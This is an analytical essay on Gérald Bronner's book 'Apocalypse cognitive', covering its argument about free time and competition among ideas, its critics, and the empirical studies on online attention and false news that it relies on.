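# Gérald Bronner's Apocalypse cognitive: free time, online attention and human weakness

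## The book, its author and its reception

*Apocalypse cognitive* ("Cognitive Apocalypse") is an essay by the French sociologist Gérald Bronner about what people do with their attention now that they have more free time and more information than any generation before them. Presses Universitaires de France (PUF), an academic publisher in Paris, published the first edition on 6 January 2021, and it became PUF's best-selling book that year. Bronner argues that ideas now compete for attention in something like an open market, that fear, sex, conflict and anger do well there, and that their success reveals lasting traits of the human brain.

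### A sociologist of beliefs

Bronner studies why people believe things, especially false or doubtful things. He was a professor at the Université de Paris when the book appeared and has held a chair at the Sorbonne since 2022. He is a member of the national academies of medicine and of technologies. His choice of subject is partly autobiographical. *Le retour « rationaliste » de la sociologie des croyances collectives* (Walzer, 2022), which draws on a series of interviews with him, describes his upbringing in a poor household with two books, the Bible and one about extraterrestrials, and his expectation as a teenager that the end of time was coming. Bronner told the story again in an interview with Léo Fabius for the magazine *Sciences humaines*, *Gérald Bronner : « J'ai cru fièvreusement en la fin du monde »* ("I feverishly believed in the end of the world") (Fabius, 2024).

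Bronner says that reading Raymond Boudon (1934–2013) as a student changed his thinking. Boudon was the leading French advocate of methodological individualism, which explains social facts by the reasons individuals have for acting or believing as they do. In *L'Inégalité des chances* (1973), for instance, he showed that the expectations of pupils and their families affect how far they go at school, while rival sociologists emphasized the school itself. He later took the same approach to beliefs. People who dance to bring rain tend to dance in the rainy season, and rain often follows, so they have some reason for their false belief. Bronner told Walzer he learned from this that one can believe crazy things without being crazy.

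Bronner combined Boudon's reasons with the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning that most people are intuitively inclined to make. Bronner (2021) explained the idea with a well-known puzzle in *La révolution numérique met-elle en péril notre civilisation ?*, a talk he gave that June at the Institut Diderot, a French think tank. A bat and a ball cost 110 euros together, and the bat costs 100 euros more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone thinks of 10 euros, but then the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120. The ball actually costs 5 euros and the bat 105. The arithmetic is primary-school level, and Bronner concludes that the pull towards 10 has nothing to do with schooling or intelligence. He calls it a mental "invariant", a trait common to the species. He considers only the temptation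 universal, since many people resist it, and his hopes for education depend on this difference between feeling the temptation and giving in to it.

Bronner had already applied these ideas to the internet in *La Démocratie des crédules* ("The Democracy of the Gullible", 2013), which sold more than 25,000 copies and made him a regular guest in the French media. The book starts from Tocqueville's remark that everyone has to take many things on trust because nobody can check more than a few of them. Bronner added that as science progresses, people have to take more things on trust. He argued that once anyone can publish, people who stop trusting scientists and journalists immediately find other sources, and he traced conspiracy theories and distrust of vaccines partly to this. *Apocalypse cognitive* (2021) adds the growth of free time and a much bolder claim about human nature.

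In *Apocalypse cognitive*, Bronner (2021) also disagrees with Boudon. Late in life, Boudon came to think that ideas resting on reasons many people can share, which he called "transsubjective" reasons, win out in the long run and then stay accepted. His favourite example was the abolition of the death penalty. Bronner uses Boudon's own concept to argue that many minds can converge on a tempting mistake just as well as on a good reason, and the 10-euro ball is a small example. Competition may then select the most satisfying idea rather than the best one.

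Whether this still counts as Boudon's sociology is debatable. Dominique Boullier, a sociologist at Sciences Po and the book's most detailed critic, finds only homeopathic traces of Boudon in it (*Le biais Bronner ou la reductio ad cerebrum*, 2021). The criticism is unkind but has some merit, since a person can state and defend a reason, whereas a bias acts before the person notices anything. Bronner holds that social facts come from a "hybridisation" of invariants of thought with variables of social life, a formula Walzer treats as the motto of Bronner's twenty years of work. It is fair to ask how much room any chapter of the book leaves for the social variables.

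### The title

Bronner uses "apocalypse" in the sense of the Greek *apokalupsis*, an unveiling, because the digital world has revealed certain obsessions of the human species. The philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who introduced the June 2021 talk, warned readers not to take the word to mean the end of the world and called Bronner an optimist. Bronner said at the talk that catastrophism did not appeal to him.

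Bronner seems to have wanted the Greek meaning of "apocalypse" in his title, but not to have minded the alarming modern one. In his foreword he writes that the use people make of their free time will determine the future of humanity, "no less". Elsewhere he describes screens as "burgling" the brain. When Walzer put such phrases to him, he admitted that they were emphatic but denied exaggerating to frighten people. He said the facts were already there, and pointed to Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro.

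### The argument in outline

Stripped of its examples, the book comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Free time has grown.** Bronner calls it "available brain time" and defines it as what is left of the day after work, household tasks and biological needs such as sleep. He puts the French total at about eight times its level in the early nineteenth century.
2. **Ideas compete for that time without gatekeepers.** Journalists, academics and others with recognised standing used to decide what reached the public. Now anyone with an account can contradict a professor of medicine about vaccines, sometimes before a larger audience. Bronner calls this the deregulation of the cognitive market, the cognitive market being the space in which beliefs, hypotheses and knowledge compete for attention and assent.
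3. **Supply follows the demand of an ancestral brain.** Producers who want to survive in such a crowd offer whatever catches attention fastest, and human attention took its shape in conditions where a missed threat could be fatal.
4. **The result exposes what we are.** Since the supply has lined up with the demand, the content that wins is a record of the demand, and so of human nature.

Bronner concludes that we must choose how to use our free time. He says the same hours can go into quantum physics or cat videos, and he wants societies to make that choice knowingly.

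A reader could accept the book's history (more leisure, fewer gatekeepers) and still reject the rest. The argument depends most on Bronner's inference from what people click on to what people are like. That inference holds only if supply follows demand. If the companies that run the platforms decide much of what users see, for reasons of their own, then the most successful content is evidence about those companies as well as about the brain. Bronner's conclusion is also a value judgment, and facts about attention can't establish by themselves that physics is a better use of an evening than cats. Bronner relies on the reader to agree, and most readers probably will.

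Bronner discusses the loss of gatekeepers mainly in the foreword, which is followed by three parts. The first, "The Most Precious of All Treasures", sets out the premise about free time. It opens with the physicist Jean Perrin, who predicted in 1930 that science would free people to develop to the limits of their brains. It then turns to machines that take over mental work, and one chapter is titled 11 May 1997, the day IBM's Deep Blue won its chess match against Garry Kasparov. The second part, "So Many Available Brains!", is about what happens when supply meets demand, with chapters on sex, fear, clashes, curiosity and self-display, leading up to one called "Revelation". In the third, "The Future Does Not Last So Long", Bronner discusses the political stories people tell about this revelation. He rejects both the story that society or the market has corrupted an innocent humanity and the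 populist story that the people's first intuitions are simply right. In the June talk, he argued that we are what the digital traces show, but not only that.

### Sales, prizes and translations

Walzer reports sales of more than 50,000 copies by late 2022, twice the figure given for *La Démocratie des crédules*. The number comes from Bronner himself, but it is consistent with the book's place at the top of PUF's list. It is a remarkable figure for a book of nearly 400 pages by an academic sociologist.

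In October 2021 the book won the Prix Aujourd'hui. According to LibraryThing's page *Prix Aujourd'hui*, a group of journalists founded the prize in 1962 for a political, philosophical or historical work that sheds light on the present, and journalists still make up the jury. The publisher's notice for the 2025 paperback also lists this award, along with the students' prize for political books (Prix étudiant du Livre Politique – LCP) and the business channel BFM's prize for an economics book. Biographical notes often group these with Bronner's awards from the *Revue des deux mondes*, the Union rationaliste and the Académie des sciences morales et politiques, but he received those three for his 2013 book.

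PUF had granted Spanish, Japanese, German and simplified Chinese rights by the time the agency French Rights wrote its English-language page for *Cognitive Apocalypse*. The page offers only a sample in English. Paidós published the Spanish edition in 2022 with a subtitle that means "how they manipulate our brains in the digital age", an odd choice because Bronner spends much of the third part arguing against the view that some "they" is to blame. The French paperback came out on 27 August 2025 with a new preface.

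### The reviews and the quarrel over rationalism

The paperback notice quotes Roger-Pol Droit of *Le Monde*, who found the essay ambitious and its success deserved, and Martin Legros of *Philosophie magazine*, who praised its original diagnosis and well-argued sense of drama. Boullier, however, cites Legros as the writer of one of the few critical reviews in the press. Both accounts may be accurate if Legros's review was mixed.

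Antoine Masingue, who teaches management at Sciences Po, was the warmest of the academic reviewers. In *L'apocalypse, c'est maintenant ?*, published in March 2022, Masingue calls the book salutary and rich in scientific material. Most of the review is exposition, and it takes Bronner's empirical claims as given. Masingue's one reservation is that relying on education alone to develop critical thinking is rather limited, and easier said than done. This is a good objection to the book, but in the June talk Bronner also wanted rules on the order in which information appears online and on how fast it spreads.

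Florent Michelot, of the Université de Moncton in Canada, gives the book a mixed review in *Bronner, G. (2021). Apocalypse cognitive* (Michelot, 2021). Michelot writes for teachers and recommends the book to them as a serious introduction to how changes in information affect daily life, but says that it departs far from scientific norms, that Bronner hurries through the many studies he cites, and that he can seem to look down on the people whose behaviour he describes. Michelot also finds the premise about free time debatable, because anthropologists since Marshall Sahlins have argued that hunter-gatherers had plenty of leisure. Michelot does not think these faults invalidate Bronner's project. That is a little generous, because if Bronner treats his sources hastily, readers have to check them before trusting the premises that rest on them.

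Walzer discusses a different worry in an article, whether a sociologist of beliefs may be a rationalist at all. Many French sociologists of religion practise what they call methodological agnosticism, suspending judgement on whether beliefs are true while they study the people who hold them. Bronner does not do this. He has called conspiracy theorists' claims rubbish (*âneries*) on air, and in the foreword to *Apocalypse cognitive* he writes of a believer whose system of ideas "alienates him without his realising it". Camille Riquier raised similar reservations in "The Credulity of the Scholar", published in the review *Esprit* in March 2021, and Bronner replied there in June with "The Hopes of the Believer".

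This is part of a longer feud. In *Le Danger sociologique* (2017), Bronner and his former teacher Étienne Géhin warned that activism was a danger to sociology. Followers of Pierre Bourdieu took themselves to be the target and replied that Bronner was himself a rationalist activist. Bronner accepts the word up to a point. He told Walzer that his activism is for the advance of science and methodical thought, as one would expect of any scientist. Walzer suggests that there are two Bronners, one who publishes in specialist journals and another, active since about 2015, who writes essays for the public and appears on television.

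Bronner's defence of his method is stronger than his critics allow. He leaves "God exists" alone because nobody can test it. "Astrology reveals character" is testable, and if it fails the test, the failure is part of what a sociologist has to explain. Nobody can explain the rain dance without saying whether dancing brings rain. But this defence covers only false beliefs, and much of *Apocalypse cognitive* is about things that are neither true nor false, such as a pornographic video or a fight between two rappers at an airport. Bronner needs a view about how people ought to live to deplore the hours they spend watching these, and here the charge that he mixes science with advocacy is more convincing.

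Boullier's complaint is more about explanation than values. He counts ten successive "reductions" by which Bronner gets from society to individuals, from individuals to brains, and finally to dopamine and other brain chemicals. Walzer objects that Boullier ignores Bronner's reservations about importing neuroscience into sociology. Bronner did set out these reservations in a 2006 article, and he repeated them to Walzer in July 2021, three months after Boullier's attack. They are much less prominent in *Apocalypse cognitive*, which, as Walzer also notes, frequently mentions the prefrontal cortex and the temporal lobes.

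## Free time and competition among ideas

### A phrase from television

Bronner borrows the phrase "available brain time" (*temps de cerveau disponible*) from Patrick Le Lay, the head of the French television channel TF1, who used it in 2004 to describe his business. In the statement, which Boullier quotes at length, Le Lay explains that an advertisement only registers if the viewer's brain is available, and that TF1's programmes are meant to make it available by entertaining and relaxing people. "What we sell to Coca-Cola", he concluded, "is available human brain time."

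Bronner takes the phrase "brain time" from Le Lay but changes its meaning. Le Lay meant a receptive mood that a broadcaster produces and sells to advertisers, while Bronner means the free part of the day, which people have whether or not the television is on. Boullier thinks Bronner should have credited Le Lay and quoted him in full, because Le Lay says in the full statement that broadcasters shape programmes to suit advertisers. Bronner prefers to explain the programmes by the tastes of the brain.

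Bronner starts from nobler hopes. Jean Perrin, who won the 1926 Nobel Prize in physics and also served as a minister, persuaded the government to divert 5 million francs from the Maginot Line, the fortifications on France's eastern border, to a national science fund. The fund grew into the CNRS, still the country's main research organisation. In 1930, Perrin predicted that science would bring an Eden, which he placed in the future rather than in a miserable past. The same year, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that his generation's grandchildren would need to work only three hours a day. He thought they would then face humanity's permanent problem of how to use their freedom and live well.

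Bronner thinks Keynes's prediction was premature but not entirely wrong, since the French now work about half as much as they did in the early nineteenth century. His view of how people would use their free time is closer to Keynes's than to that of Perrin, who assumed they would develop their minds.

### The eightfold increase

In the printed version of his June 2021 talk, Bronner's figure of eight times comes with a chart that ends in 2020 at 1,139,000,000, with no unit on the axis. That number equals 67 million, the population of France, times 17. Seventeen years of free time in a lifetime is plausible, whereas 17 hours a day would leave only seven for sleep, work and chores. The chart therefore probably shows person-years, the free years of everyone in the country added together.

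On that reading, much of the increase comes from population growth and longer lives rather than from more leisure. France had about 29 million people in 1800, so population growth accounts for a factor of 2.3, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 per person. Part of this comes from longer lives, since French life expectancy at birth rose from roughly 35 years in 1800 to about 82 now.

| | 1800 | 2020 | Factor |
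|---|---|---|---|
| Available brain time, all of France (million years) | 142 | 1,139 | 8 |
| Population (millions) | 29 | 67 | 2.3 |
| Available years per person | 4.9 | 17 | 3.5 |
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 35 | 82 | 2.3 |
| Available hours per day of life | 3.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

Most readers who hear "eight times" will think of the measure in the last row, which increased by about half. This rough estimate averages over infants, workers and pensioners. A weaver working a twelve-hour day in 1800 had far less than 3.4 hours, and a working parent today may have far less than five.

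Marianna Eskantar (Εσκαντάρ), who reviewed the book for a Greek insurance newspaper, writes that the share of a French lifetime spent at work fell from 48% in 1800 to 11% today. This must mean waking life, since 48% of all hours would be eleven and a half hours of work a day from birth. The share fell by a factor of more than four, while working time, by Bronner's account, only halved. The difference is probably because people now start work later and live for many years after they stop, which would mean that a good part of the free time belongs to the young and the retired.

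Bronner said in the talk that his figure includes demographic change, but he has not always been so careful. Markert (2023), in *How digital media affect our brain*, asked him what he meant by available brain time. Bronner told her to take a normal working day and subtract work, sleep, washing, meals and time stuck in the metro, and then said that what is left has grown eightfold. He mentioned pensions and life expectancy among the causes, but not population. A reader would conclude that a working day now contains eight times as much free time as in 1800, which would mean the French then had less than forty minutes.

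It is also unclear what counts as available brain time. Bronner told Markert that screens take up to eight hours a day in the United States and absorb nearly all available brain time, but the French average for available brain time is only five hours. Some screen use must therefore cut into other time, possibly sleep, since Bronner says that about half of young adults wake at least once a night to check their messages. In the discussion after the talk, he also gave compulsory schooling to the age of sixteen as an example of French society using its available brain time well, though few pupils would consider lessons free time.

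### Why start in 1800?

Boullier objects to the starting date. Around 1800, industry and wage labour were making working hours easier to count and, according to Boullier, longer. He says medieval workers had nearly thirty feast days a year, "or 11 weeks", and worked less than people did in the twentieth century, though a summer working day could be very long.

Thirty days are only about four weeks, so Boullier must be including Sundays, which bring the total to around eighty. A French employee today has two-day weekends, five weeks of paid leave and eleven public holidays, or close to 140 free days. Boullier's comparison may hold for 1910, when most workers had little time off besides Sundays, but it is hard to believe for 1990.

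Still, he is right that a series beginning near a low point will exaggerate the trend. Bronner has no figures from before the nineteenth century. He told his audience that one may suppose people lived no better in the Middle Ages, but that is a guess. Michelot, who cites Sahlins on the leisure of hunter-gatherers, thinks the real history was less linear than Bronner allows. So "more than ever before" is unproven. Bronner could drop the claim with little harm to his argument, because the rest depends only on people having many free hours now and on somebody wanting to fill them.

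### Will AI free more time?

In 1848 the writer Théophile Gautier hoped that machines with iron arms would take over all tedious and disgusting work, leaving the citizen time to cultivate his mind. Bronner quotes him and extends the idea to mental work. He devotes successive chapters to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, what he calls the computers' lightning war, and "Externalisation", his word for handing mental tasks to machines. As Masingue summarises the argument, industrial technology freed people from physical labour, and artificial intelligence will add to their available brain time by relieving them of some of their thinking.

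Machines have taken over tasks, but it is less clear what happens to the time this saves. AI might save a scientist several hours a week by reading papers and suggesting hypotheses. Someone still has to test the hypotheses, and the backlog grows if AI suggests them faster than the laboratory can test them.

Scientists are unusual workers, since many of them like their work and decide for themselves how much of it to do, but a case like this would still be awkward for Bronner. A researcher who still has ideas to test has little reason to go home early and probably spends the saved hours on other work.

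Bronner's own history suggests why. He attributes the fall in working time to laws of 1841, 1892, 1900 and 1919, to paid holidays and to higher productivity. Productivity made shorter hours affordable, but much of the reduction needed legislation. Nothing in "externalisation" requires employers to shorten hours, as those laws did. An employer whose staff finish a report in half the time can send them home, ask for two reports or employ fewer people. Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* predicted that automation would bring mass unemployment, but Bronner dismisses that prediction as excessive, so he can hardly be relying on layoffs to supply the free time.

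After the talk, Jean-Paul Krivine, the editor of the magazine *Science et pseudo-sciences*, said that societies now pay far more people than before to be doctors or sociologists. He argued that this too is a use of available time, and one that does not depend on what individuals would choose on their own. Bronner replied that only individuals make decisions, not society, and then turned to schooling. Krivine's point deserved a longer answer, because if societies use freed hours for new professions, available brain time may grow much more slowly than machines improve.

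### The cognitive market

Many things compete for people's free time, however much of it they have. Theories of the world, moral doctrines, political programmes and novels all compete in what Bronner calls the cognitive market, and they survive only if people give them some of their brain time. He dates the market's deregulation to the first twenty years of this century.

The supply of information has grown much faster than the time people have for it. Bronner says that the world produced eight times as much data in 2010 as in 2005, while brain time in France took two centuries to grow by the same factor. Data is a poor measure of ideas, since a video can take up more storage than the complete works of Kant, but there is clearly far more to read and watch than anyone has time for.

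Unlike Boudon, Bronner doubts that free competition among ideas favours the best ones. Boudon's optimism was fairly guarded, however. He accepted that public opinion can go badly wrong, and he expected good ideas to win only in the long run and when social conditions allow. His favourite example, the abolition of the death penalty, is not ideal, because a law can outlast the opinions that produced it. Bronner also points out that real markets for ideas are far from perfectly competitive. Some ideas hold a monopoly or share an oligopoly because of the way they spread, whatever their merits.

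One of Bronner's first examples of a false idea that finds an audience is the flat Earth. Believers held their first international congress in 2018, and he counts more than a million YouTube videos in favour of the theory. He asks why free competition doesn't make such claims disappear. One answer is that publishing costs almost nothing, so an idea with very few followers can stay in circulation forever. The theory's survival is therefore weak evidence that competition favours it. For evidence that false ideas actually beat true ones, Bronner relies on a study of how fast false news spreads on Twitter.

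Another of Bronner's figures fits Boudon better. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said that humans evolved over millions of years and that God had no part in it rose from 9% in 1983 to 22% in 2019. Bronner mentions this to temper enthusiasm, because more than 70% still held some religious view of the matter. But the share more than doubled over a period that includes the whole history of the public web. This is one belief in one country, and Bronner admits that any answer about the long run has to be speculative. Boudon was talking about much longer stretches of history, so evidence from two decades of social media can't refute him.

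### Who pays, and who regulates?

In Bronner's market, people give attention in exchange for ideas. But someone who watches a flat-Earth video to laugh at it gives it as much attention as someone who comes to believe it. Bronner has ideas competing for both attention and assent, and he moves rather freely between the two.

Masingue notes that online information has monetary value only if someone sees, reads or clicks on it. Much of the revenue comes from advertisers, as it did at TF1. If sellers answer to advertisers as well as users, what they offer may not accurately reflect what users want. Bronner also told Markert that 1% of social media accounts, including those of radicals and conspiracy theorists, produce 33% of the available information. Although everyone may publish, the zeal of a small minority affects what is available, as does public demand.

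The market metaphor helps explain why the most satisfying product is not always the best. Someone who buys a leaky umbrella gets wet and buys a different one next time. But someone who believes that the Earth is flat suffers no inconvenience, and someone who refuses a vaccine puts other people at risk too. Bronner uses the economists' term for such harms to others, negative externalities, and concludes that politicians have a duty to deal with them.

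"Deregulation" is the weakest part of the comparison, because it suggests that somebody once regulated this market in favour of truth. Bronner's own foreword gives examples of the opposite. Religious authorities could send a dissenter to the stake, and some thirteenth-century thinkers protected themselves by holding one thing true as philosophers and another as Christians. In 2017 the Turkish authorities decided to remove Darwin's theory from school biology textbooks. Regulation did not end with the internet either. Bronner said in the talk that Google is wrong to claim it does not administer the truth, because a search engine puts some results ahead of others, and so "this market is regulated". He is right, so his "deregulation" is better described as a change of regulators, from editors and professors to companies that order search results and news feeds.

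Even that change is incomplete. When a retired general asked whether the digital revolution was weakening elites, Bronner warned against exaggeration and said that the information that circulates most, online and offline, still comes from conventional media. This is a large concession, and one of his own examples supports it. He blames journalists for damaging trust in the AstraZeneca vaccine by giving prominence to rare cases of thrombosis, which means the fear reached the public through gatekeepers.

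## What online attention is said to reveal about human nature

Bronner's central premise is that an idea's appeal may lie in its audience rather than the channel that spreads it. This could explain why fear of a vaccine can spread through newspapers as well as social media. In his foreword, he writes that competition for attention "unveils our nature" and so allows a realistic anthropology of the species.

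### From a noisy party to the internet

A guest at a noisy party can follow one conversation and hear the others as a hum, but Bronner says the guest will probably notice if somebody across the room says their name. Psychologists call this the cocktail party effect. The brain evidently keeps processing the talk it seems to ignore, and some of that talk catches our attention. Bronner thinks that talk of sex and the sound of a quarrel do so in the same way. He treats the internet as a worldwide party where producers learn to offer what catches attention.

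The effect is good evidence that attention has a filter, but weaker evidence that evolution determined what the filter lets through, since people have to learn their own names. Attention to sex and quarrels may have evolved, but each case needs separate evidence.

The party example also helps to separate attention, choice and endorsement, which Bronner's argument tends to treat as the same thing. Attention is a guest turning round at the sound of a quarrel before deciding anything, and choice is walking over to listen. Endorsement is the guest's judgement on the way home, when they may be glad they listened or wish they had spent the evening talking to a friend. Laboratory tests of what people notice first measure attention, while searches, clicks and shares measure choices among the things somebody has put on the screen. To learn what people endorse, researchers have to ask them, and the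 answers aren't always accurate.

### The baits

Masingue gives the fullest list of the "baits" in the book: fear, conflict, anger, comparison with others, sex, novelty and unfinished stories.

Sex is probably Bronner's strongest example. He says pornographic videos are by far the most watched in the world, even in societies whose religious authorities condemn them. Before the web, erotic services soon accounted for half the traffic on the Minitel, the French network of home terminals. Since this appetite appears on two such different technologies, and despite official disapproval, it is unlikely that either created it. Bronner adds that he makes no moral judgement about this and worries far more about anger.

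Bronner attributes the pull of comparison to people's wish both to fit into a group and to stand out from it, which according to Masingue produces a good deal of frustration and envy. He argues that novelty attracts people because a species has to explore. To explain the appeal of unfinished stories, he draws on the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik, who described in 1927 how much people dislike leaving a task incomplete. Television series exploit this dislike, and Bronner does too in the title of his chapter on curiosity, "You'll Never Guess What This Chapter Is Going to Tell You About…".

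A list this long is hard to test, because almost any popular video will fit something on it. (Cat videos, Bronner's own example of how people might spend their brain time, fit it rather badly.)

The evolutionary story is most detailed for fear. An ancestor who ran from a noise in the bushes lost little if it was only the wind, while one who stayed put when it was a predator might lose everything. The nervous therefore left more descendants, and Bronner concludes that we are the heirs of the cowards of the past. He cites a study in *Nature* in which people underestimated the distance of approaching objects, taking something 100 metres away to be at about 60. He also says that people intuitively multiply very small risks by ten or fifteen, and illustrates this with a curve by the economist Drazen Prelec. In Prelec's formula, a probability *p* carries the weight

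*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^α)

in a person's decisions. With α at 0.65, a typical value, a chance of 1 in 100 weighs as much as about 7 in 100 should, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 as much as 3 in 100. Bronner's multiplier is therefore reasonable for chances of a few in a thousand. But the curve applies to gains as well as losses. It helps explain why people buy lottery tickets, so it is evidence for hope as much as for fear.

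Bronner admits that the evolutionary explanation is fairly speculative. It also doesn't explain why people choose to read frightening articles when their nervous ancestors ran away from the bushes. Bronner has to assume that people want to inspect a threat from a safe distance, which is plausible, but a tendency to flee doesn't establish it.

On anger, Bronner says that people shown a set of faces with different expressions tend to spot the angry one first. He finds this logical because the main predator of humans is other humans. A fight within the group also matters to bystanders, who may have to take sides. The experiment with faces tests only attention in the strict sense, so it doesn't show whether people want to keep looking.

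### Booba, Valls and Finkielkraut

Bronner's own evidence is mostly Google search data. He checked when the public had searched most for three well-known Frenchmen. Searches for Booba, a rapper with a twenty-year career, peaked when he fought another rapper, Kaaris, at an airport. Searches for Manuel Valls, who was prime minister during the terrorist attacks of 2015, peaked when a man slapped him during the Socialist primary campaign. Searches for the philosopher Alain Finkielkraut peaked twice, when protesters drove him out of Nuit debout, an occupation of a Paris square, and when Yellow Vest demonstrators shouted abuse at him.

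The examples are memorable, and the one about Valls is better than it looks, because search interest in him was higher after the slap than even after the attacks. However, people who wanted news of the attacks had little reason to type the prime minister's name. Google scales such charts to their own highest point, so they don't show how many people searched. Bronner's charts also start in April 2015, so they leave out most of Booba's career, Valls's appointment as prime minister and Finkielkraut's election to the Académie française.

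A more basic problem is that people search for a name when something has happened, so a fight prompts searches in a way that a body of philosophical work doesn't. A fair test would compare fights with other sudden events, such as prizes, weddings and deaths, using a list of people drawn up in advance. Someone who looks up an assault on a former prime minister may also simply be following politics.

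Bronner, who calls his method "a bit artisanal", finds that more people search for Nabilla, a reality television star, than for Jean Tirole, a Nobel laureate in economics. Boullier is scathing about this. He is equally unimpressed by a finding Bronner takes from Seth Stephens-Davidowitz's study of American searches, that men ask Google more questions about their penis than about any other part of their body. Boullier suggests that a man may want to know, once in his life, whether he is normal. The same objection applies to many of Bronner's figures, because a large number of searches may come from a few obsessed people or from a great many who are briefly curious.

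### What people pass on

On anger, Bronner cites a study of Weibo, the Chinese counterpart of Twitter, and another from the United States. He reports that the most viral messages had an angry emoticon, and Masingue cites the book's figure that users relay angry messages six to seven times as often as others. A claim about the whole species needs this kind of agreement between very different countries. But both networks let users pass on a message in a second in front of an audience, so the result may be due as much to the networks' design as to the brain.

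Bronner's main evidence that falsehood beats truth comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They took claims that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed, searched Twitter for replies that linked to those verdicts, and traced each reply back to the original tweet and its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 "cascades", each made up of one tweet and the chain of retweets that followed, involving some 3 million people between 2006 and 2017.

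In his June 2021 talk, Bronner wrongly summarised the result as showing that false information is "six times more viral" than true. Vosoughi and colleagues found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Since true stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, the figure describes unusually successful stories. The measure closest to "more viral" is the chance of a retweet, which was 70% higher for falsehoods after the researchers allowed for the original poster's followers, activity and time on Twitter. Bronner is more accurate in the book, where he writes that false information travels six times faster.

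Seventy per cent is still a lot, and the finding has held up fairly well. Fact-checkers choose what to check, which could distort the sample, so Vosoughi and colleagues had three students judge another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had examined. The results were nearly identical, and removing automated accounts did not change the main conclusions.

*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) narrowed the claim. The original study found that falsehood also spread more broadly and "deeper", through longer chains of people. These differences disappeared when Juul and Ugander compared only cascades of the same size. If a true story and a false one have each reached 100 people, the pattern of retweets does not show which is false. False stories simply pass from person to person more easily. Stanford University's account of this research,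 *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), adds that the reasons are unclear.

Another reason for caution about depth is that Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who got a story from whom. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), the potential for error in these reconstructions grows with the size of the cascade.

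People pass on false stories more readily than true ones, and Bronner concludes that credulity has a large competitive advantage. Boullier objects that the original study, by Vosoughi and colleagues, is about novelty and has nothing to do with credulity. The study compared rumours with a sample of the tweets that users had seen in the previous sixty days. False rumours differed more from what those users were used to than true ones did, and drew replies with more words of surprise and disgust.

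Boullier is right that the study doesn't measure belief, but he overstates the case for novelty, since Vosoughi and colleagues write that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets". Novelty is also one of the baits Bronner describes, so he could accept the correction and keep most of his argument. Vosoughi supported Bronner's view of human nature in an interview with The Outline, an online magazine, where he attributed the result to "something that has always existed in human nature", which Twitter had only amplified. That is Vosoughi's opinion, and data from a single platform can't confirm it.

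### Do fear and anger win clicks?

A better test of Bronner's baits would randomly show people different versions of the same story. The American website Upworthy did this between 2013 and 2015 to find out which headlines attracted the most readers. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They registered their predictions before they saw the data.

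Overall, "Negativity drives online news consumption" found the bias towards the negative that Bronner would expect. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1%. These effects are small. An average headline got 139 clicks for every 10,000 times it appeared, and one more negative word would raise that to about 142.

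The results for particular emotions fit Bronner's argument much less well. The table shows how the odds of a click change when the share of words expressing an emotion rises by one standard deviation.

| Emotion in the headline | Predicted effect on clicks | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More | +0.7% |
| Joy | Fewer | −0.9% |
| Fear | More | −0.7% |
| Anger | More | No clear effect |

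Fear, which Masingue presents as the strongest bait, made readers slightly less likely to click. The data on anger were inconclusive, so a small effect is possible. An exploratory analysis linked outrage and disapproval to more clicks.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may influence what people share in public more than what they read in private. People share to show which side they are on and to look after their reputations. If so, the anger on Weibo and Twitter is partly a performance and a poor guide to what individuals want to see in private.

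All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so the experiments can't establish whether people prefer frightening stories to calm ones. Counting words is also a crude way to detect fear. Upworthy's headlines attracted fewer clicks as time went on, and Robertson and colleagues suspect that the style worked best while it was new. Readers seem to have tired of it within a couple of years, even though the appetite it appealed to may be 300,000 years old.

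### How much false news do people read?

One of the most awkward findings for Bronner's thesis came from the Fondation Descartes, a French institute that studies information and public debate, while he chaired its scientific council. For *Comment les Français s'informent-ils sur Internet ?* ("How do the French get their news online?"), Cordonier and Brest (2021) recorded the internet activity of a representative panel of 2,372 adults on all their personal devices for thirty days in the autumn of 2020. The participants spent 3% of their online time on news, or 4.9 minutes a day. About fifteen seconds of that, or 5%, went to sources that a specialist company had classed as unreliable.

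False news doesn't seem to have taken over this market. Traditional media dominated the list of most visited sources. Still, 39% of the panel visited at least one unreliable source during the month, and those people spent 11% of their news time on such sources. Cordonier and Brest also couldn't see people's personal social media feeds, where a good deal of false news may circulate.

The other 97% of the time is less reassuring for anyone who hoped, as Jean Perrin did, that free people would develop their minds. It doesn't prove Bronner's view either, because it includes shopping and messages to friends as well as pornography and quarrels. The study suggests that he should worry less about people's false beliefs and more about how little news they read.

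### What people say they want

When researchers ask French people what they want, the answers don't much resemble the baits used to attract their attention online. A survey by Fondation Jean-Jaurès, L'ObSoCo and Arte (2024) describes an "exodus" of people escaping from news they find repetitive, conflictual and a source of anxiety. In a large survey by Arcom, the French media regulator, 44% of respondents said they used social networks for news every day, but most preferred news that media organisations had selected and edited, even online (Aschieri, *S'informer*, 2026). People also don't believe everything they see. According to *Informations jugées fausses en ligne*, from the national statistics office Insee, 56% of internet users in 2023 had recently come across information they judged false or unreliable, and 48% of those people had checked it.

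Such answers deserve some suspicion. Cordonier and Brest found that 39% of their panel claimed to have consulted the news site *20 Minutes*, while only 28% had, and that trust in a source was barely related to using it. Bronner might say that people give the respectable answer and then click on conflict, but the gap could equally mean that they click on things they would sincerely rather not see, as smokers can sincerely want to quit.

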